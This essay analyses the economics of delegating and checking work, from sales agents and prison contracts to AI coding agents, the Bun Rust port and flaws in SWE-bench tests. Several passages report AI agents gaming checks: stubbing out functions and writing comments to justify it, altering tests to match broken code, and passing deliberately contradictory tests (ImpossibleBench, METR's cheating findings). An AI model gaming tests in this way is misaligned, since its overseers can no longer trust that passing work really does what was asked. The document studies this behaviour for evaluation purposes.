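Holmstrom and Milgrom, who also draw on a related study by Anderson and David Schmittlein, report that the perceived difficulty of measuring sales was the best predictor of whether firms used employees or outside sales agents. They add that firms often used employees in some districts and agents in others, which makes it less likely that the pattern only reflects differences between companies. Anderson found that employees were also more common where products were complex and hard to learn, and where districts required a lot of work other than selling.

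The weak point of this evidence is that it relies on managers' perceptions. A manager whose firm already employs its own sales force may say that performance is hard to measure to justify that choice.

Research on city services partly avoids this problem. Levin and Tadelis (2010), in *Contracting for Government Services*, compiled data on whether American cities provided services with their own staff or paid somebody else to do it. They separately asked 23 city managers to rate thirty common services on how easily a city could measure and monitor performance, whether the requirements were routine and predictable, and whether a city would be stuck if its contractor caused trouble. The ratings therefore weren't simply the cities' assessments of their own decisions.

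Levin and Tadelis found that cities were less likely to contract out services that a panel of 23 managers rated as harder to write and enforce contracts for, although politics also mattered. Trevor Brown and Matthew Potoski reached a similar conclusion in 2003, using managers' ratings of how easy common municipal services were to measure. But Levin and Tadelis's panel was small, and a service that cities have always run themselves may seem hard to contract out because few managers have tried it. Their ratings also combine measurement with other difficulties, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of checking costs.

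Both kinds of study compare two forms of delegation. A manufacturer that employs its salespeople still delegates, because its managers don't do the selling. It has replaced commission with supervision, which also takes time but doesn't require measuring each person's results. This research therefore suggests that expensive measurement changes how people delegate, but it provides much less evidence on whether they delegate at all.

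### What a prison contract leaves out

Prisons are harder to outsource because some of the most important results are difficult to write into a contract, as Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997). A government can specify cell sizes and meals, but it can't easily specify how guards should use their judgement when a fight starts. A contractor could therefore save money by hiring less experienced guards without breaking the contract.

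Suppose a change saves a prison contractor $100,000 a year and causes $150,000 worth of extra violence and injuries. The contractor keeps the savings and doesn't bear the harm, so it goes ahead, and society loses $50,000. A public prison manager needs the government's approval for the change and keeps little of the savings, so has much less reason to propose it.

Weak incentives can also lead public managers to pass up harmless savings. If a cheaper way of running the kitchen saves $100,000 and harms nobody, the contractor will adopt it, but the public manager may not bother. The contractor also has more reason than a public employee to improve quality, because it can ask for a higher price in return. In the model, it has to share that gain with the government, so it still invests too little in quality. The paper concludes that contracting out is best when cost-cutting does little hidden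 damage, or when contracts or competition can limit the damage, and that the case against it is stronger for prisons than for services like rubbish collection.

Patrick Bayer and David Pozen tested this in *The Effectiveness of Juvenile Correctional Facilities* (2005). They used records of young offenders released in Florida, where for-profit companies, nonprofit organisations, the state and counties all ran facilities. Judges and officials don't send offenders to facilities at random, so the researchers adjusted for factors including each person's criminal history, the security level the judge had assigned and their home area. The for-profit facilities cost the government less per release than the nonprofit and state ones, but the people they released were more likely to reoffend than those from any other type of facility. Over time, the extra reoffending cancelled out the savings relative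 to nonprofits, even counting only the cost of locking people up again.

As a hypothetical example, if a for-profit facility saves $3,000 per release and each further confinement costs $50,000, a rise of six percentage points in the share of people who return to custody wipes out the saving. A city auditor who looked only at the annual bill would miss the added cost.

The nonprofit facilities were contractors too, and their former inmates reoffended less, so contracting out can't be the whole explanation. The difference fits Hart and colleagues' concern about providers that keep what they save. Researchers could measure reoffending, but checking was difficult because the results came long after each person's release and a fair comparison needed detailed data on who went where. The study controlled for far more than earlier ones had, but it may still have missed some differences between the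 groups.

### A cheap check first, then a selective one

The contract problem takes a new form in AI services. A customer who pays for an expensive model usually can't see which model produced the answer, so the provider could use a cheaper one. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that one party can cut corners where the other can't see it. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies how to pay providers by results when checking results is expensive.

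In one example, checking uses up the entire gain from delegation. Suppose a good model costs the provider $1 to run and produces an answer worth $2 to the customer, while a bad model costs nothing and produces a worthless answer. The customer can tell the answers apart only through a $1 inspection. To make the good model worthwhile for the provider, the customer has to inspect the answer and pay $1 if it is good. The customer therefore spends $2 on an answer worth $2 and gains nothing, even though the answer is worth $1 more than it costs to produce.

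One proposed solution is a two-stage check. The customer first looks at an easy-to-check but unreliable signal, such as the length of an answer, and then decides whether to inspect the work thoroughly. This can catch errors as well as dishonest providers. Suppose an agent produces 100 drafts, of which 10 are bad, and a thorough check takes 20 minutes and never fails. A one-minute check flags nine of the bad drafts and, by mistake, nine good ones. Checking every draft thoroughly takes 2,000 minutes. Checking them all quickly and then inspecting the 18 flagged drafts takes 460 minutes, but one bad draft escapes. The two-stage check is better unless avoiding that error is worth more than the 1,540 minutes saved, or about 26 hours.

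Saig and colleagues used existing benchmark results to calculate what such contracts would achieve. For general questions, they used 805 prompts and three OpenAI models, and assumed that an answer better than one from GPT-4 was worth $2. The cheap signal was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters. In the best contract, the customer paid $0.03 for each long answer without inspection, had people inspect the short ones, and paid $0.47 for each good one. The customer gained an average of $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the best contract without a second stage.

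One study used data on 500 bug reports and modelled a programming contract with two initial tests and eight optional ones. When the optional tests were cheap, it was best to run them on code that had passed both initial tests. As they became more expensive, it was best to run them only on code that had failed both, and eventually not at all.

These are calculations from benchmark data, so they don't show how real providers would respond. The 14% gain is modest and depends on the assumed $2 value and on prices for models that are now old. Providers could also easily game a length threshold once they knew about it.

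In theory, random inspection could cut costs much further. In the $2 example, the customer could inspect one answer in a hundred and pay $100 if it is good. The provider still expects $1 per answer, but the customer's inspection cost falls to one cent per answer. Rarer inspections and larger payments would reduce it even more. Saig and colleagues call this extreme unrealistic, because no provider wants to depend on a tiny chance of a huge payment. They find that random inspection can still help under more realistic limits, such as a rule that an inspection may lower the payment but never raise it. Random checks should be more practical for AI services than for builders because of the larger volumes. A provider handling 10,000 answers a day would have about a hundred of them inspected and earn a fairly steady income.

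### How an AI agent differs from a contractor

All these contracts work by paying somebody, but an AI agent receives no wage. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) treats an agent as if it maximised the user's payment minus its own costs, and acknowledges that this partly conflates agents with the companies that provide them. The assumption is reasonable for decisions that the company makes. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) analyses an agent that chooses a model and a computing budget and receives a share of the value it produces. Above a certain share, switching to a better model becomes profitable for the agent.

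To see where that threshold comes from, suppose a cheap model costs $1 to run and produces $6 of value, and a better one costs $4 and produces $12. A provider that receives half the value earns $2 after costs with either model. With any larger share, it earns more from the better model.

Payment can't fix a mistake that the best available model makes anyway, which limits what a firm gains by bringing the work in-house. Manufacturers that hired their own salespeople could supervise how those people worked. A firm that runs an openly available model on its own computers mainly gains certainty about which model it is using, so the provider can't cheat it, but the model will still misread a contract as often as before.

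Paying by input, Barzel's alternative, is also difficult with AI. An employer who pays by the hour can at least see whether someone is at their desk. Most AI services charge for tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, and Saig and colleagues cite earlier work pointing out that customers see the bill but not the tokens behind it.

An agent also has no career to protect and no assets that a customer could claim, so any compensation has to come from the company that provides it or the one that uses it. The provider's reputation works like the canner's brand as long as customers notice errors. But when the provider updates its model, customers need to test it again, as they would if the canner changed its peas.

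It may be possible to give agents something like a reputation of their own. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes using an agent's length of service, the memory it is allowed to keep and its record with a user as incentives. It adds that a contract gives an agent an incentive only if the agent's behaviour can respond to the contract. That has to be measured for each agent, but is easier to assume of people, who usually care about keeping their jobs.

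Other differences make an agent easier to check than a contractor. A firm can run an agent on several hundred old tasks with known answers before trusting it with new ones, whereas few contractors would do that many unpaid trial jobs. The firm can then estimate the agent's error rate cheaply, provided the old tasks resemble the new ones and the model didn't see the answers in training.

Rerunning a task can also serve as the cheap first check. Suppose an agent is wrong 10% of the time and its errors are independent. If the firm runs each task three times and has a person check only those with differing answers, the person reviews 27% of the tasks, and at most one in a thousand gets through with a wrong answer. If the agent makes the same mistake every time on some tasks, its three answers will agree and the person won't review those tasks.

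An agent can also leave a complete record of its steps, so people can monitor its inputs, as Barzel describes, in more detail than most human workers would tolerate. If an agent was supposed to read 200 contracts and the log shows that it opened 188, a person or a simple script can spot the missing 12 in seconds. Records of an agent's reasoning are harder to use. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that even if people could observe an agent's internal states, they couldn't reliably infer what it intended. Barzel also says that watching the input is a good substitute for measuring the output only if the relationship between the two is well understood. A log can show that the agent opened a contract, but a person may still have to read the contract to find out whether the agent understood it.

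## Software that comes with automated tests

Code is the standard example of work an agent can do with little supervision because programmers automated much of their checking long before AI agents existed. A compiler turns source code into a program the computer can run and rejects code that breaks the language's rules. A type checker rejects code that, for example, multiplies a customer's name by a price. A test suite runs the program on prepared inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. All of these can reject a bad draft before anyone reads it.

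Other tools reduce the damage from the remaining errors. Version control stores every change, so a team can undo a bad one. In a staged release, a team gives a new version to a few users and watches for crashes before releasing it to everyone. In Lijo's model of checking, a shorter check is enough when errors do less damage.

Suppose half of an agent's drafts for a one-hour task are bad, and the tests reject nine in ten of the bad ones. If the agent keeps retrying until a draft passes, about 91% of the drafts that reach a person are good. If the person spends five minutes on instructions, they can then spend up to about 50 minutes checking a draft and still break even, compared with 25 minutes without the tests. This assumes the tests already exist and the extra attempts don't take up the person's time.

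### From an issue to a merged change

An agent's work on a program usually begins with an issue, which is a written bug report or request for a feature. It ends when the team merges the change, meaning that they add it to the shared code. A typical loop looks like this:

| Step | Check | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone writes the issue | Is this change worth making? | A person |
| The agent edits its own copy of the code | Did it touch only the files it was allowed to change? | Automatic |
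| The agent builds the program | Compiler and type checker | Automatic |
| The agent runs the program | Test suite | Automatic |
| The agent opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change | An AI reviewer looks for faults | Automatic, but less reliable |
| The team considers the pull request | Does the change do what the issue's author wanted, and did the agent alter any tests? | A person |
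| The team releases the change to some users | Crash reports and error rates | Automatic alarms, with a person deciding what to do |

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an example of the automatic part in *Multi-Agent Coordinated Method-Level Refactoring of Rust Code*. The task was to replace a call to a small helper function with the helper's own code, without changing the program's behavior. They started from a deliberately faulty draft, which made the replacement correctly but also skipped an item when stepping backwards through a list. The draft compiled, but a test for the last of four items failed because the code returned number 2 instead of number 3. The system sent this failure to the AI model, which restored the original step, and the new draft passed.

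The same researchers also had AI reviewers check changes before the tests ran, using six good changes and six they had broken on purpose. A single specialist reviewer rejected all the broken changes and none of the good ones, which halved the number of test runs. A panel of reviewers rejected all the broken changes but also two good ones because of unmeasured performance concerns. Twelve changes is a very small sample. The tests would have caught every broken change anyway, so the reviewers saved computer time but no human time.

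The tests can only protect the team if the agent leaves them alone. In *Agentic Code Review*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) advises people to read changes to tests more carefully than changes to the code, because an agent may break a behaviour and then alter the test to match. He also suggests reviewing according to risk, so that a changed setting gets a quick look, while code that handles payments gets tests, two different AI reviewers, a security check and a person who knows the system. Even when a change passes every test, maintainers often reject it.

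### The Bun port

Bun, a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, is a nearly ideal case for delegation. People download its command-line program over 22 million times a month. Bun was originally written in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory by hand, and memory mistakes caused many of its crashes and leaks. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of those mistakes.

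*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, was the only engineer supervising them. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, and the agents ran on a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5 model. Sumner therefore had reasons to present the project well, though he also describes what went wrong.

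Sumner began by discussing with Claude for about three hours how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. One agent translated each file, two more looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. None of the code worked at this stage. The compiler then produced about 16,000 errors, which the system divided among 64 agents as a list of jobs. Once the program ran, the failing tests became the next list. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port when every test passed on all six platforms Bun supports.

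The AI reviewers saw only the changed code, not the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. One of them found a bug in code that had compiled without errors. The code used a library to close a connection later but freed the connection's memory immediately, so the library would have used memory that had already been freed.

The agents also took shortcuts. When told to make everything compile, some replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, which a compiler accepts, and wrote long comments justifying the workarounds. Sumner caught this because he was reading the agents' output. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

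### What the old program contributed

Sumner started with a finished program that already did what the new one should do, which most projects don't have. The old code served as the specification, so he didn't have to write down how thousands of functions should behave, and the reviewing agents could compare each Rust file with its Zig original. People who knew the old code could also understand the new code, because he had asked for a close translation and postponed any redesign.

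The tests were just as important. Bun's developers had written them in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs, so the same tests worked whether Bun was written in Zig or Rust. On one Linux system, they made nearly 1.4 million checks. Bun's team had built this test suite over years, and the 11 days don't include that work.

Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year to do the port by hand. Assuming, for illustration, that an engineer costs $250,000 a year, that comes to $750,000. The model's usage would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. If the five people who signed the later release announcement had worked only on the port for all 14 weeks between the merge and the release, their time would have cost about $340,000, for a total of roughly $500,000. The real total is probably lower, because they also built many new features in those weeks.

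Delegation therefore looks worthwhile, but this rests on his own estimate. He also says the team would never have done the port by hand and would have kept fixing bugs one at a time, so the saving compared with that alternative is unknown.

The tests also let some errors through. By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions (things the port had broken), all of which the team had fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig's *assert* always runs the code inside it, while Rust's *debug_assert!* leaves that code out of release builds. In one place the port had put a necessary step inside a *debug_assert!*, so release builds skipped it, which broke live reloading for some web projects. In another, an agent had left a placeholder value that cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that real projects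 reached.

Nineteen regressions is few for a program of this size, and other translations with weaker tests have gone worse. C2SaferRust uses a language model to rewrite an automatic Rust translation of common Unix commands, and keeps a rewrite only if the tests that passed before still pass. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (2026) compared four of these commands with the original C programs on 8,574 cases and found nine defects, all in rewrites that the system had recorded as passing. One made a command that should print the last N bytes of a file print the last N lines. Another lost 4,095 bytes of the file that its own test used, but the test missed the loss because it sent the output to a special file that simulates a full disk.

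Even the 8,574 cases were a weak check. When the researchers planted 1,892 bugs in the starting code, the cases caught only 20% of them. Some of the bugs they missed were harmless, but of the 935 that the researchers couldn't show to be harmless, 619 were in code that none of the inputs reached. An old program can supply the right answer for any input, but somebody still has to choose inputs that run all of its code.

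### What has happened to Bun since

Anthropic moved its coding agent, Claude Code, to the Rust version of Bun on 17 June, two months before the stable release. Willison (2026), in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, confirmed this by searching his own installation, where he found the names of 563 Rust source files. Sumner says startup became 10% faster on Linux and otherwise hardly anyone noticed the change. The database company Prisma had run into memory leaks and connections that failed to recover after a pause in the old version. Prisma tested the Rust version against the same faults and reported that it handled them perfectly.

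In May, Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* relayed complaints that somebody had changed tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says the port didn't skip or delete any tests, but that doesn't rule out changed ones. A changed test isn't proof of cheating, though. One test expected Bun to refuse a file nested 25,000 levels deep, and failed because the new version used less memory and could read the file.

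*Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), a personal digest and so a weak source, summarises a bug report about code that the compiler treated as safe but that could leave the program pointing to memory it no longer owned. The proposed fix marked the code as unsafe, because Rust's guarantees depend on programmers marking risky code this way. By July about 4% of Bun's Rust code was in blocks marked unsafe.

The stable release was also delayed. *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* (Piirainen) lists a series of announced dates that passed without a release, beginning with 7 July. *Bun 1.4* (Bun, 2026) announced the release on 20 August. The team then fixed 202 issues in v1.4.1 on 4 September (Bun, 2026, *bun v1.4.1*) and another 166 by 10 October (Sumner, 2026, *Bun v1.4.3*). Those totals cover the whole project, including its new features, so they don't show how many bugs the port introduced.

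Meanwhile, the project's agents were producing changes faster than the team was dealing with them. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, counted 1,277 open pull requests from Bun's automated account on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July, an increase of about 67 a day. By mid-August, Piirainen counted more than 5,000 open pull requests in the project. Some may be duplicates or experiments that nobody plans to merge, but someone has to look at them to find out.

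### When people can't review fast enough

Code review used to keep up with programming because, as Osmani points out, a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. Agents now write code faster than a senior engineer can read it. A separate study of 802 developers (He et al., July 2026) found that their pull requests rose to 2.09 times the baseline, while merge and revert rates stayed flat.

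Suppose a team used to open 100 pull requests a month, merge 80 and later revert 2. At the same merge and revert rates, it would now open 209, merge 167 and revert about 4. If each review still takes half an hour, reviewing grows from 50 hours a month to about 105. The team gets much more done only if it finds the extra 55 hours or shortens each review.

A flat revert rate is a good sign, but it only covers errors that people notice and undo. It would not count code that works but makes the program harder to maintain years later.

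Osmani also cites much worse figures from Faros AI, a company that analysed data on 22,000 developers. As teams moved from low to high AI use, the median review took more than five times as long, and pull requests merged without any review rose by 31%. The ratio of incidents to pull requests more than tripled. Osmani warns that Faros sells products to teams with these problems. Teams that adopt AI heavily may also have changed in other ways, so the figures don't isolate the effect of AI.

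In September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180%, while software releases rose by only 30%. Both could be true if, for example, writing code is 36% of the work behind a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. The team could then release 1.3 times as often. The other 64% would include deciding what to build and testing it with users, as well as review. Some of the extra activity may also be longer code or work split into smaller steps. These results fit the claim that checking limits the gains from AI, but they don't show that it is the main limit.

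Teams can save reviewers' time by sorting changes before anyone reads them in detail. Osmani has agents sort incoming pull requests by risk, spends a few minutes confirming the ones labeled safe, and reads the risky ones carefully. He cites a study of 33,707 agent-written pull requests in which about 28% merged almost instantly, while agents often abandoned the others once reviewers gave subjective feedback. He also recommends using two different AI reviewers, though they may still miss the same problems as the agent that wrote the code.

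### The METR trials

The best-known experiment on whether AI speeds up programmers is now mainly of historical interest, because it tested tools from early 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave 16 experienced open-source developers 246 issues from projects they knew well and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer with AI, and Lijo notes that they misjudged their own speed-up by about 40 percentage points. These developers were hard to help because they already knew the code, so H was low and there was little manual work to save.

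Lijo reproduced the 19% from METR's public data and showed that other reasonable summaries give different numbers. The 19% is an average of proportional changes, in which a short issue counts as much as a long one. Total working hours rose by 34%, or by 24% after adjusting for the AI issues having looked slightly longer from the start. The uncertainty is also large because there were only 16 developers. One method suited to small samples gives a range from just below zero to 42% for the 19% figure.

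The average also doesn't show how often AI helped. Developers did each issue only once, either with or without AI, so nobody knows how long it would have taken them the other way. Lijo calculates that AI could have saved time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the issues. Fixing problems after review took 14.9 minutes per issue with AI and 9.7 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

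METR ran a follow-up with newer tools in late 2025 and reported on it in 2026. Developers who returned from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, or 25% less when Lijo counted total hours, but there were only nine of them. METR also warned that the developers were no longer submitting a fair sample of their work. Between 30% and 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

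Suppose a developer has ten one-hour issues, and AI halves the time on four of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 20% of the total time. If the developer keeps those four issues out of the trial, the trial will measure no saving. METR's figure may therefore understate the benefit, and the trial can't show by how much.

### How curl's volunteers ended up doing the checking

In all these cases, the team that used the agents also did most of the checking. The maintainers of curl, a free program that a huge number of devices use to transfer data, had to check work they never asked for. Since 2019 curl had paid rewards to people who reported security vulnerabilities. Anyone could ask an AI system to write a convincing report in minutes, send it in and hope for money, with almost nothing to lose if the report was false.

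In July 2025, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in a blog post, *Death by a thousand slops*, that about 20% of that year's security reports looked like worthless AI output and only about 5% described a real vulnerability. Three or four members of the seven-person security team read each report, and each spent between half an hour and three hours on it, so a report took at least 1.5 hours of work. At that minimum, the team spent about 10 hours reading for each real vulnerability in earlier years, when more than 15% of reports were genuine, and about 30 hours at the 5% rate. AI wasn't the only cause of the increase, since many of the other false reports may have been honest human mistakes.

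Stenberg ended the rewards at the end of January 2026, after curl had paid out more than $100,000 in total. By April he was saying that the worthless AI reports had largely stopped, and that good reports, most of them written with the help of AI, were arriving in greater numbers and taking up hours of his day. These reports are useful to curl, but a person still has to confirm each fault, judge how serious it is and fix it.

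Curl has an extensive test suite, but it can't check a written claim that some unusual input would let an attacker in. The claim is much quicker to check if the sender includes a short program that triggers the fault. Osmani recommends a similar rule for pull requests, that reviewers should not look at a change until the sender supplies its purpose, the test output and proof that somebody ran the code. The sender then does some of the checking before a volunteer does the rest.

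## Code that passes its tests but misses the intent

Automated tests save people time only if code that passes them does what somebody wanted. When it doesn't, the result is apparent verification, where the work has passed a check but still misses the intent. This can happen because the tests don't cover the input that breaks the code, because they check for the wrong behaviour, or because the agent tried to pass them instead of doing what the person asked.

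Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from bug reports and feature requests in open-source Python projects. A model gets the report and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a patch (a proposed change to the code). The benchmark then runs tests the model hasn't seen. Some came with the human fix, and others check that the rest of the program still works. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of these tasks that software engineers screened for OpenAI in 2024.

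### Tests that miss the failing case

One task was to change how Django, a framework for building websites, passes a database password to another program, which accepts it only as text. The human fix converted the password to text first. The test used only the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches that left out the conversion passed. They would fail for anyone whose settings store the password as a number.

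In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had AI models write extra tests to catch patches that passed the original tests but were wrong. The models first wrote tests for code that the existing tests didn't run, then invented plausible but wrong patches and wrote tests to catch them. Of the 11,041 patches from thirty leading agents that passed the original tests, 2,184 (about 20%) failed the new ones. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth.

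Some of those 2,184 patches may be fine, because tests modelled on the human fix can require incidental details of that fix. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, an audit of 33 studies, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) note that Yu's team found such tests in 53 of the 500 tasks and revised or removed them before the main evaluation.

Another study, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), found inputs on which 29.6% of passing patches behave differently from the human fix. Wu and colleagues report that the researchers examined 77 of these suspicious patches by hand, judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51. It is often unclear from a bug report which of two behaviours is right.

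*Decided or Open?* (2026) points out that extra tests can show that a patch is wrong, but passing them doesn't show that it is right. A benchmark that counts a patch as a success whenever it hasn't been shown to be wrong therefore reports the highest score the evidence allows.

### Tests that ask for the wrong thing

Agents often write the tests for their own code, so an agent that misreads the request can repeat the mistake in the tests. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment on 449 tasks with two older models. Among the patches that passed the AI-written tests, 22% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 33% of GPT-4o's failed the benchmark's withheld tests. After the models revised their patches and more of them passed the AI-written tests, these shares rose slightly, to 25.5% and 35.9%.

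Newer models write tests that catch more wrong patches but also reject many correct ones. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang et al., 2026) collected 82,579 patches for 619 tasks and ran AI-written tests on all of them. Tests by GPT-5.6 Sol rejected 88.6% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. Tests by Claude Opus 4.8 were more balanced, rejecting 74.1% of the wrong patches and accepting 76.5% of the correct ones. Even the best agent's tests reproduced the bug and judged every patch correctly on only 9.2% of tasks. That standard is harsh, since each task had over a hundred patches on average and the researchers had left out the easy tasks.

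In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a test for a bug in the web server Caddy, which failed to start if its default settings listed several addresses. The test ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, so it accepted a patch that the official tests reject. It also required an error message for an empty list, so it rejected a correct patch. The bug report mentions neither the order of the addresses nor the error message.

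Tests written by people have the same flaw. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks, each reviewed by at least six engineers, that found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, the tests for Pylint, a code-checking tool, load a helper function named *get_annotation*. That name isn't in the request, so a working solution that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the request left out. One human-written change to SymPy, a maths library, fixed three bugs at once. The request describes only one of them, but the tests check all three.

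OpenAI picked those 138 tasks because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Even if every other task were sound, about 82 of the 500 (16%) would still be flawed.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. A review led by AI agents found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review with five engineers per task found 249. Some tests were too strict, and the engineers marked 9.4% of all tasks as having tests too weak to catch incomplete work.

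These benchmarks score OpenAI's models, so OpenAI has some interest in blaming the tests for failures. But flawed tests also inflate scores. The best models pass 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro, so even if they pass every sound task, they must also pass at least a third of the 30% that are broken. Weak tests explain some of that, and memory may explain some too. In the older benchmark, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the request didn't name, and GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from Django's published release notes.

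A test that rejects half of the good drafts effectively halves p, the chance of getting a usable one. Retrying takes little of the delegator's time if the agent works unattended. The bigger danger is that the agent keeps retrying until it produces whatever passes the faulty test.

### Agents that aim at the test

Agents may also treat passing the tests as the goal. To measure this, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered tests to contradict the written request. They told the agents to follow the request when the two conflicted, so an agent could pass only by disregarding its instructions.

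GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected result was wrong, and 54% of those in which the tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained programming problems with one wrong expected result, it passed only 2.9%. Honest work couldn't pass any of these tests, so an agent probably games ordinary tasks much less often. But OpenAI's audits suggest that tests that reject honest work are fairly common, and an agent working for a firm will encounter some of them.

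Gaming also makes it hard to say how capable a model is. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of software task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. The estimate depends almost entirely on how one scores those attempts:

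| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Even the lowest could be too high, because undetected cheating counts as success.

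### What maintainers reject

SWE-bench doesn't measure whether a project would accept a patch. To test this, METR paid four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, to review 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks, in a study published in March 2026. The patches came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers accepted each patch or asked for changes, without being told whether a person or an AI had written it.

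The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68%. METR treated that as the best achievable score, so a model whose patches the maintainers accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%. On this scale, the models scored an average of 24.2 points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap is 34.9 points. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

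The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as strict with AI patches as with human ones. This assumption matters a lot, because a reviewer who rejects a third of the changes the project once accepted is partly judging by taste.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed the tests: poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program, and failure to fix the problem. The mix varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches that left the bug in place. With Claude 4 Opus, many patches that would previously have failed the tests passed, and their only fault was poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality, while GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code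 that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR attributed "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors.

A team that doesn't care about house style would reject less. The gap depends heavily on the project, and was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest.

The result has other limitations. The newest model tested dates from late 2025. Each model got one attempt, whereas a human contributor would read the comments and revise. The maintainers worked without their usual automated checks, though METR also told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI patches. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better prompting would fix many of the problems.

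It is also unclear whether the gap is growing. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated ones, but with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was only 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend.

METR also converted the scores into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when scored by the tests and about 8 minutes when scored by the maintainers. Joel Becker, one of the researchers, has argued that gaps of this size close quickly when AI capabilities double every three to six months. At that rate, a model would reach 50 minutes by the maintainers' standard in about 8 to 16 months. But its test scores would rise too, so the tests could still overstate its ability by the same factor.

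### How long review and repair take

METR asked the maintainers how long each review took (V in the break-even condition) and how long they would have needed to write the change themselves (H), but it did not publish their answers.

METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and much smaller study, gives some idea of repair times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks that took maintainers an average of 1.3 hours, and it passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. The researchers read 15 of its changes and found none that could be merged as is. They estimated that the changes would take an average of 42 minutes to repair, or 26 minutes for those that had passed the tests.

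Delegation can still save time with those figures. If instructions take 5 minutes and repair takes 26, a person saves time on a 78-minute task as long as the review takes less than 47. But the 26-minute figure is based on only four changes, and METR calls the estimates very rough.

Projects often decide quickly whether to merge an agent's work. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' fixes for slow software, half of the merged fixes closed within 1.2 hours and a quarter within about six minutes. These times include any wait before review, so the review itself may have been shorter. Six minutes is enough to read a short change, but hardly enough to measure whether it made a program faster. Rejected fixes took a median of 24 hours, though some closed only because nobody had responded. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), which examined 717 agent proposals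 by hand, warns that acceptance rates reflect a project's workflow as well as the quality of the code.

### When a free check loses time

Tests seem to make the break-even condition easy to meet. If a task takes an hour by hand, instructions take 5 minutes and the agent keeps trying until the tests pass, the person seems to save 55 minutes. V looks like zero, and p looks like 100% because every draft they receive has passed.

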